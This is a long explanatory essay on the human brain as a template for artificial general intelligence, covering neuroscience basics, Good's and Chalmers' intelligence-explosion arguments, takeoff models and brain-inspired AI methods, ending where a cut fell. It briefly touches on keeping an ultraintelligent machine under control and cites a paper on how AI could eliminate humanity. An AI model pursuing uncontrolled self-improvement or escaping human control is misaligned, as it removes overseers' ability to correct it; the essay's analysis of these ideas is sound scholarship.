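# The human brain as a template for artificial general intelligence, and what it implies for a technological singularity

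## The brain, neural networks and the idea of an intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including learning a new job without being redesigned. The human brain is the only system that indisputably has this range, and it runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain for decades. Some propose going further by copying how it learns, or even copying one particular brain in full.

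The brain also matters to a debate about what would follow AGI. Designing AI is intellectual work, so machines with human abilities could do it, and each improvement might make the next one easier. An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating progress driven by AI systems improving AI. Many writers expect it to bring a technological singularity, a period of change too fast for people to foresee or follow. Whether the brain gives any reason to expect this depends partly on neuroscience and partly on what the argument for an explosion assumes.

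### Neurons, synapses and the cortex

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Branching fibres called dendrites carry input from other neurons to the cell body, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries output away. Input shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse of about a millisecond, called a spike, down the axon. A neuron's spikes are all much the same size but vary in timing and rate.

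Axons end at synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron, and activity can change that strength for hours or years. Activity can also create and remove synapses. Neuroscientists call these lasting changes synaptic plasticity, and most regard them as the main physical basis of learning.

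The cortex is the folded sheet of neurons, a few millimetres thick, that forms the brain's outer surface. Perception, language and planning all depend on it. Its layers look broadly alike across regions that do different jobs, so some researchers suspect that the whole cortex uses a single learning procedure. Other structures lie beneath the cortex, including the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, and the hypothalamus and brainstem, which regulate drives such as hunger.

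The usual textbook figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024) showed in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that data from so few brains fit any average between about 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average between 61 and 73 billion. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men, and nobody has explained why. The number of synapses is even less certain, at 10^14 or more, which is over a thousand per neuron. This uncertainty hardly matters for AI, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands.

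### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of units that each do a small calculation. A unit multiplies every incoming number *x*ᵢ by an adjustable number *w*ᵢ, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output *y* is then an input to units in the next layer. Weights roughly correspond to synapse strengths, and the largest networks have more than a trillion weights.

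Training begins with random weights and a measure of error, the loss *L*. Gradient descent changes each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the loss:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ

Here *η* is a small step size, and the derivative is the amount by which the loss would change if that one weight changed slightly. Computing a trillion derivatives one at a time would take far too long. Backpropagation computes them all together by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back to the input, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network once.

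A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind today's chatbots and AI agents, learns in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words. If the network gave the actual next word a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, a checker scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more probable.

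Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units and store what they learn in the strengths of the connections between units. Artificial units usually pass numbers to one another in step with a clock, while neurons send spikes whenever they reach a threshold. No one has found a mechanism in the brain that does what backpropagation does, although several groups have proposed approximations to it. Brains also learn as they are used, whereas developers of LLMs normally train a model and freeze its weights before releasing it. The released model can use the text it is given and notes from earlier sessions, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

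AI systems also have the advantage over brains that anyone with the hardware can copy them exactly, memories included, and identical copies can pool what each of them learns (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

### What counts as general intelligence

The term AGI was first used with a comparison to the human brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge wherever a human would otherwise have to. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again independently in 2001. Burnell and colleagues instead propose testing machines on ten human faculties, including learning and memory. They would assess what a machine can do in each, regardless of how it does it, so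 AGI would not have to resemble a brain.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *A Definition of AGI*, defining AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this across ten equally weighted abilities, on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which is roughly what one would expect of systems with frozen weights.

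### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published the classic version of the argument. It takes up only a few lines of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity.
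2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, that includes machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, the work of improvement can be spread across many AI agents, human researchers and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The argument therefore doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

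The paper is also about the brain, though people who quote its famous passage often leave this out. Good held that designing an ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both. Most of the paper develops a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning, and it predicts that the first such machine will probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Good thought a machine with ordinary human abilities would be poor value, but he guessed that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

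The weak point in Good's argument is the fourth step, where he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or might take thirty years to do it, and neither would be an explosion.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to close such gaps by splitting the argument into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after. The amplification premise is that soon after that will come superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or lack of interest stops intelligent systems from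 using their ability to create others. Chalmers allows generous timescales of centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers bases two arguments for equivalence on the brain. The first is that the brain is a machine, machines can be simulated, and a good enough simulation of a brain would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster. Opponents can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or that the brain does something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that an artificial system could use the same processes, since his argument does not confine AI to ordinary computers.

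Extension requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can refine the algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation does not look extendible by itself, because past a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulations might still help indirectly, by running faster than people or by teaching researchers how thinking works.

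Amplification depends on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but finds the thesis plausible because the modest difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing also had training and colleagues, and one invention does not show how returns behave over fifty generations.

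In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the same issue to a nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depends on *k*, the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one, with a higher *k* producing faster growth. The counterpart of *k* in AI is the return on intelligence reinvested in improving intelligence. Yudkowsky expects high returns because an AI could enlarge and speed up its own "brain", which no human inventor has been able to do. The opposing argument is that many problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, in which case self-improvement would die out.

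### Singularity and takeoff

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann applied the word to technology, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later popularized it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded" and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause it, and that fast growth without such intelligence would produce only a glut of riches.

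Genewein and colleagues note that growth in AI capability leads to a literal singularity only if the percentage growth rate itself rises with capability. Let *x* stand for capability. If d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, and *x* never reaches infinity. If d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², each doubling takes half as long as the last, and *x* becomes infinite at a finite date. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years of designers' working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years.

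Physical limits would intervene long before that, so people nearly always use "singularity" in the looser sense of change too fast to foresee or follow. Chalmers uses it for the intelligence explosion itself, which would cause such change. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

### Reaching, exceeding and accelerating

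Talk of a singularity often treats three events as one: AI reaches human level, AI exceeds it, and progress accelerates. They can come apart.

AI can exceed people at some tasks before it matches them overall. Genewein and colleagues list work by AI systems in 2026 that includes a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still don't consider present models general enough to be AGI, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Progress can also accelerate without any mind smarter than a human. Yudkowsky describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which an economy of emulated human brains that anyone with a computer can run doubles in size every few months. However, if returns diminish fast enough,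 AI could reach human level or somewhat beyond without causing significant acceleration.

In a model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can bring superintelligence forward by far more than human-level AI. The strongest feedback in the model brings human-level AI forward by about 19.5 years and superintelligence by about 91, which shortens the interval between them from 72 years to less than six months. These figures are not forecasts, because the thresholds are illustrative, but they show why a date for AGI alone is a poor guide to the speed of takeoff.

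### Where facts about the brain could matter

Facts about the brain bear most directly on Good's premise that people can build the machine. The brain proves that a physical object of modest size and power can have general intelligence. Yet neuroscience could also make the goal look remote. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most experts believed. If they were right, computers at the time were as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of the brain's computing power, and Vinge accepted that there might then never be a singularity.

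A human-level machine is not yet ultraintelligent, and Good's argument for getting from one to the other depends on his guess that about double the cost would be enough. Whether that guess is right depends partly on what limits human thought. If the limits are skull size and the body's energy supply, a machine can escape them with more hardware, but if they come from the way brains learn, more of the same circuitry may add little.

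No evidence from neuroscience is needed to show that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The claim that each generation of machines will improve sufficiently on the last is the hardest to assess using neuroscience, because it depends on how much progress research produces when machines do it, and on chips, experiments and money. The design of the cortex might still matter. If its power comes from one short learning procedure, whoever found that procedure could greatly increase the ability of machines in a single step. Engineers would have to work through the parts one by one if that power comes instead from a great many specialised parts.

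## What it means to copy the brain, and what AI has taken from it so far

"Brain-inspired" is a loose term. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) points out that the brain is partly modular, so imitating the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, is quite different from imitating the part of the cortex that processes simple visual features. People use the brain as a template for AGI in at least five ways, and each requires different knowledge of it.

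### Five uses of the brain

The least demanding way to use the brain is as proof that general intelligence can exist in matter, which requires only that people have general intelligence and that brains are physical objects. This doesn't show that engineers can find another arrangement of matter that produces it, or that one very different from the brain would fail. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further and hypothesise that a general intelligence needs a body, because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But all those examples also have cells, and few people think that AGI needs cells. Their better argument is that acting on its surroundings gives an agent the experience it needs to understand them.

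Researchers can also use the brain to estimate how much computing power, energy or experience a machine should need. This requires a measurement of the brain and a way to convert it into units that apply to machines, but no theory of how thinking works. The conversion is usually the hard part, because synapses don't perform floating-point operations and children don't learn from text alone.

Engineers who use the brain as a source of principles build simplified versions of its features into machines. Their facts about the brain have to be right, and they also have to guess which features of neural tissue are useful and which result only from evolutionary accident or from being made of cells.

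A more ambitious plan is to reproduce the brain's learning algorithm and let the machine learn the rest from experience. Researchers would need to know the rule by which synapses change, the signals that steer those changes, and whatever innate wiring the rule depends on, but not the synapses of any particular person.

Whole-brain emulation, by contrast, copies the brain's structure neuron by neuron. It needs little theory of intelligence but an enormous amount of data on which neurons connect and how each one behaves. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the history of AI so far is mostly evidence about copying the brain's principles and algorithms.

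### Convolution, attention and replay

The best-documented borrowing comes from vision. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, called simple cells, fired when an edge at a particular angle appeared in a small patch of the cat's view. Others, called complex cells, responded to such an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger patch. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell pools the output of several simple cells that prefer the same angle. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a neural network that alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of similar design to read handwritten postcodes.

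Networks of this type are called convolutional. A unit at position (*i*, *j*) looks only at a small patch of the image *x*:

*y*(*i*, *j*) = *f*( Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) · *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*) )

The sum runs over the positions (*a*, *b*) in the patch, and the weights *w* are the same wherever the patch lies. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels therefore needs 25 weights. Connecting every pixel of a 256 × 256 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take about 4.3 billion weights. Sharing weights also reduces the training data needed, because a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere.

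*The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, cites convolutional networks as a direct borrowing from the visual system. That is fair, but neuroscience supplied only the local patches and the alternating layers. The shared weights, which greatly reduce the training data needed, were an engineer's simplification. Convolution applies identical copies of each filter across the image, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had reported in 1959 that the patches to which neurons responded varied in width from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, and that many were lopsided. The brain also has no known way to keep the synapses of distant neurons equal.

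Attention is a harder case, because likeness to the brain and descent from it are easy to confuse. In psychology, attention is the ability to concentrate on some of what the senses deliver at the expense of the rest. Some early computer models of visual attention did take inspiration from this. The version that led to LLMs had a more practical origin. Translation networks used to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network refer back to individual words of the original as it wrote the translation. The transformer, the 2017 design on which most LLMs are based, uses a form of attention in every layer. For each word it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers. Word *i* gives word *j* the weight

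*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists, and the output for word *i* is the sum of the values *v*ⱼ multiplied by these weights.

None of this came from recordings of neurons. Psychologists usually explain human attention by the brain's inability to process everything at once, whereas a standard LLM compares each word with every earlier word in its input. Etter lists attention among the features that AI shares with human perception, which may be true but doesn't show that neuroscience helped anyone invent the transformer. In 2021, four years after the transformer was designed, James Whittington and colleagues showed that a version with modified position encoding closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus.

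It is similarly unclear how much neuroscience contributed to experience replay. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons in the rat hippocampus that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again when it slept. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, published in full in 2015, stored its most recent million frames of play and trained on random samples of them. In a test on the game Breakout, removing this store cut the score from about 317 to 10. DeepMind called the mechanism biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992 as a way to learn more from each experience. DeepMind also had a statistical reason to use it, since consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network learns poorly from a run of such examples. Neuroscience may have made replay more attractive to DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis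 Hassabis had written a doctoral thesis on the hippocampus. Replay is now also a standard method for reducing forgetting in neural networks.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The closest match yet between an AI algorithm and the activity of neurons concerns reward. An agent that gets rewards only occasionally needs some way to judge the situations in between. Let *V*(*s*) be its estimate of the total future reward it can expect from situation *s*. Suppose it moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r* on the way. If its estimates were right, *V*(*s*) would on average equal *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The difference between the two is the temporal-difference error:

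δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

A positive δ means that things have turned out better than expected, and a negative δ that they have turned out worse. The agent then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + αδ

The agent doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because it learns from the change between one estimate and the next.

Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice, worth a reward of 1, always follows. With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and all values starting at zero, the juice is unexpected on the first trial, so δ is 1 when it arrives and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces an error of 0.5 because nothing predicted it. The juice also produces an error of 0.5, because the light's value now predicts half of the reward.

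| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ at the time of the juice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, but with no juice | 1 | −1 |

With practice, the error moves from the reward to the earliest signal that predicts it. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

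Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning tasks of this kind. These neurons lie deep in the brain and release dopamine across large parts of it. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the recordings followed the same pattern. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and not at the juice. When the experimenters withheld the juice, firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice should have come.

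The algorithm was older than this discovery. Richard Sutton had set out temporal-difference learning in 1988, and by 1992 Gerald Tesauro had used it to train a strong backgammon program. Sutton and Andrew Barto had started from psychologists' models of how animals learn that one event predicts another, so their work drew on studies of animals' behaviour, not their neurons. AI research later came first again. In 2017, AI researchers published a method that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of one average, and in 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported signs of something similar in the dopamine neurons of mice.

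A match found afterwards can still be useful to engineers because it suggests that the method isn't a dead end, since at least one system with general intelligence appears to use something like it. But the match covers only part of how brains learn. The dopamine signal goes to a great many synapses at once and indicates whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, without indicating which synapses contributed to it. Etter notes that such a global signal is probably not the main way the brain identifies those synapses.

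### The learning rule that nobody has found

Working out which connections to change, and in which direction, is called credit assignment. Artificial networks do it by backpropagation, and Etter gives several reasons why brains probably don't. Backpropagation needs exact derivatives. It sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, although synapses generally work in one direction. The error at each layer depends on the output of the whole network. Backpropagation also keeps learning separate from use.

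Researchers have looked for substitutes for backpropagation that a brain could plausibly run. If **e** is the vector of errors at one layer and *W* the matrix of weights leading into that layer, backpropagation multiplies **e** by the transpose of *W* to get the errors one layer further back. Feedback alignment multiplies **e** by a fixed matrix of random numbers instead. The network can still learn, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback pushes them in a useful direction. Another method uses only the sign of each weight when passing errors back, and in some cases approaches the accuracy of backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A third approach sets a target level of activity for each layer, and its latest forms come close to backpropagation on image classification.

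All of these methods are attempts to match backpropagation, which Etter still regards as the state of the art. They help explain how a brain might do something similar, but so far they have not given engineers a better way to train machines. Etter also discusses another biological constraint, which is that most neurons either excite or inhibit the cells they connect to, whereas an artificial unit can do both. Networks built with this division can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if their inhibitory units are set up correctly, but no more efficiently.

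Etter acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build neuroscience into AI, and suggests that the failures often reflect gaps in what neuroscientists understand. That may well be right, but it is hard to test, because if failures count only against current neuroscience, no result could count against copying the brain. Experiments that remove the brain-like component and measure what changes are more informative.

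### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A small network published in June 2025 led to such an experiment. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the brain a "compelling blueprint" and bases the network's design on three facts about it. The cortex has a hierarchy, in which higher areas form more abstract representations. The levels work at different speeds, which Wang and colleagues link to slow brain rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second and fast ones of 30 to 100. Connections run backwards as well as forwards, so the brain can refine a first impression.

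The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) accordingly has two modules. The low-level module *f*_L updates its state *z*_L at every step, using the puzzle *x* and the state of the high-level module:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*)

The high-level module *f*_H updates only once every *T* steps, after the low-level module has had time to settle:

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L)

An outer loop then runs the procedure again from where it stopped, up to 16 times, and training corrects the answer after each pass. Wang and colleagues also drew on biology when choosing how to train the model. Ordinary backpropagation through a loop has to store every intermediate state, which they considered implausible for a brain. HRM therefore backpropagates only through the last update of each module, on the assumption that the states have stopped changing by then. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two modules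 do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

HRM has 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. LLMs have since scored well above both, but the result was striking for such a small network, and millions of people saw posts about it.

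ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested HRM itself. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on tasks that are not available online, which ARC Prize still considers impressive for the model's size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. That gap may have little to do with hierarchy, because HRM used more computation.

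The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

Other experiments by ARC Prize cast doubt on how general HRM's skill was. The model had trained on example pairs from the tasks it would be tested on, though not on the test questions themselves. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from learning each test task separately. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. People can solve such puzzles the first time they see them, which is the ability the benchmark was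 meant to measure.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and dropped the comparison with the brain. The Tiny Recursive Model has one two-layer network, where HRM has two four-layer networks. It keeps a current answer *y* and working notes *z*, revises the notes several times, then revises the answer, and repeats. On this reading, HRM's high-level state was the draft answer, which explains why two states are useful without reference to the cortex. With 7 million weights, the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards.

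Jolicoeur-Martineau also put HRM's features back one at a time and tested the effect on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. HRM scored 55.0% on these puzzles, and a version of the new model scored 87.4%. Splitting the network into two again, one for each level, reduced accuracy to 82.4%. Backpropagating only through the last updates reduced it to 56.5%, close to HRM's score. This shortcut, which Wang and colleagues had defended partly as more plausible for a brain, reduced accuracy more than any other part of the design. A variant with working notes at several time scales also did worse, at 77.6%, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

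Repetition is the brain-like feature that has held up best. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reads the later analyses as evidence that HRM's gains come largely from recurrence (repeated use of the same network) rather than hierarchy. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and other recurrent transformers steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells per puzzle. Neuroscience deserves some credit, since feedback connections were one of the three facts Wang and colleagues started from. But programmers could have thought of using a loop without studying the brain, and ARC Prize notes that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already combined a refinement loop with a learned signal for when to stop.

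Repetition may matter less on the ARC puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the tiny model reached most of its final accuracy at the first step. Voting across its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points. Without the puzzle's identifying code, the model got nothing right.

These experiments show that one simplified version of cortical hierarchy contributed little to one small puzzle-solver. Hierarchy may still be useful in the cortex, or in a larger system with more varied work to do. The experiments also show how easily people can credit a result to an appealing idea about the brain when it has other causes. Wang and colleagues' paper included no table showing the effect of removing each component, so readers couldn't tell whether the hierarchy was responsible for the result.

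### How much AI still takes from neuroscience

Judging how common such borrowing is requires more than individual cases. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte examined citations between the two fields and found that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, such as methods for analysing data, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts rather than recent findings. Duarte concludes that surprisingly little of the machinery behind AI's latest achievements comes from neuroscience, which is consistent with the history of attention and of HRM.

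Two replies in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* series argue that neuroscience has had a larger influence on AI. Kim Stachenfeld, who works in both fields, points to the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience, and to design choices in current AI that parallel supposed properties of the brain. The rising number is compatible with Duarte's view, because AI publishing has grown so quickly that neuroscience could have a shrinking share of it and still gain papers every year. The parallels are weaker evidence, since engineers and evolution can arrive at the same solution separately. The other reply holds that citations may understate the influence, because people carried ideas between the fields. This objection is stronger, since a researcher who trained in neuroscience may get an idea from it and cite only the computer science that made the idea work, but such influence is also much harder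 to measure.

The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), describes neuroscience and AI as having grown apart. It suggests that AI will probably help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. If that order is right, those insights could come after engineers have built AGI without them.

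### The bitter lesson and the case for NeuroAI

In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton gave a general reason to expect little from copying the brain. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, methods that make good use of more computing power, chiefly search and learning, have beaten methods that build in what people think they know. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers put human insight into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. Others overtook them with simpler methods and faster computers.

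Convolution fits the pattern because its structure, borrowed from the visual cortex, was a substitute for data and lost its value once there was enough data to learn that structure from scratch. In 2020 researchers at Google applied a nearly standard transformer to images, without the built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million.

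The opposing programme is NeuroAI, and one of its leading advocates is the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, he calls reverse-engineering the brain the most natural strategy for building machines that can do any task a human can. He expects such machines to learn from less data, use less energy and balance several goals more flexibly. Evolution has had 500 million years to refine behaviour that is difficult for AI, such as stalking prey or moving through cluttered surroundings. Some of Zador's examples are dated. He describes AI as mediocre at planning over multiple time scales, but the large software translation that Genewein and colleagues list suggests otherwise. His remarks about physical skill hold up better. Engineers cannot yet copy the way animals balance goals. Zador grants that nobody fully understands it, in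 part because nobody has clearly stated the computational problem.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as human ideas about space, objects or good chess positions. He wants researchers to build in only methods that can discover such things. The brain's learning algorithm, if somebody found it, would be such a method. The bitter lesson is therefore a stronger argument against copying pieces of the brain's architecture than against copying how it learns. One reason to want the algorithm, according to Fellous and colleagues, is that animals learn on time scales from seconds to a lifetime, which an LLM with frozen weights cannot match.

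Zador could still reply that the lesson applies only where computing power and data are plentiful. Robots can't collect experience as easily as a company can collect text, so a structure borrowed from the brain may keep its advantage in robotics for a long time. The image experiments support this, since convolution performed better while data was limited.

### Training on brain recordings

Researchers could also apply the bitter lesson to the brain. They would record the activity of many neurons, train a network to reproduce it, and let the network find any underlying principles. One essay in The Transmitter urges neuroscientists to take this approach and train large models on vast amounts of data. According to another essay there, models trained on neural activity can already generalise partly across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that the activity follows rules a machine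 can learn.

Those models predict the activity of neurons, but the proposal that matters for AGI is to use recordings of that activity to improve AI systems. Zhe Li and colleagues tried a small version in 2019. They showed photographs to mice, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and trained an image classifier so that pictures that produced similar activity in the mice also produced similar activity in the network. The classifier became more resistant to noise and to deliberate tampering with the images. In 2024 Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Zador, suggested fine-tuning larger systems on brain data, partly in the hope of making them safer.

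Data is the main obstacle to training a network on brain recordings. Text is available in trillions of words, while recordings of single neurons in people come mostly from patients undergoing surgery or treatment and cover a minute fraction of the brain. Scanners outside the skull cover all of it, but each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons. Such training may also fail to reveal the brain's own learning rule. A recording captures what a brain does after years of learning, so a network could imitate it well and still learn new things by backpropagation.

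## Neural plasticity and continual learning

People keep learning for decades, and new knowledge rarely wipes out what they already know. But an artificial network trained further on new material can lose its old skills, and eventually its ability to acquire new ones. Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience without either loss. Brains do this by changing their synapses. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about how a synapse changes, but much less about how the brain determines which synapses to change.

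### How synapses change

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form, the rule changes the strength *w* of a synapse by

Δ*w* = *η* · *x* · *y*

where *x* is the activity of the sending neuron, *y* is that of the receiving neuron and *η* is a small step size. Everything in the formula is available at the synapse itself, which makes the rule plausible for a brain. It is also unstable. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again, so something else must keep the growth in check.

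In 1973, Timothy Bliss and Terje Lømo sent rapid trains of electrical pulses into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits and found that synapses there stayed stronger for hours. Later experiments showed that a synapse usually strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Etter attributes this effect, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, to a receptor that lets calcium into the receiving neuron only when the sending neuron has released its chemical signal and the receiving neuron is already excited. A large inflow of calcium makes the receiving neuron add receptors at that synapse.

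Spike timing can't fully explain learning, because its window is only tens of milliseconds wide and many actions have consequences seconds later. Much of the evidence for it also comes from slices of brain tissue, after many repeated pairings of spikes. Etter describes a slower process in the hippocampus, behavioural timescale plasticity, in which a long surge of voltage in a neuron's dendrites changes synapses that were active within seconds of it. The neuron can start responding to a particular place after a single trial.

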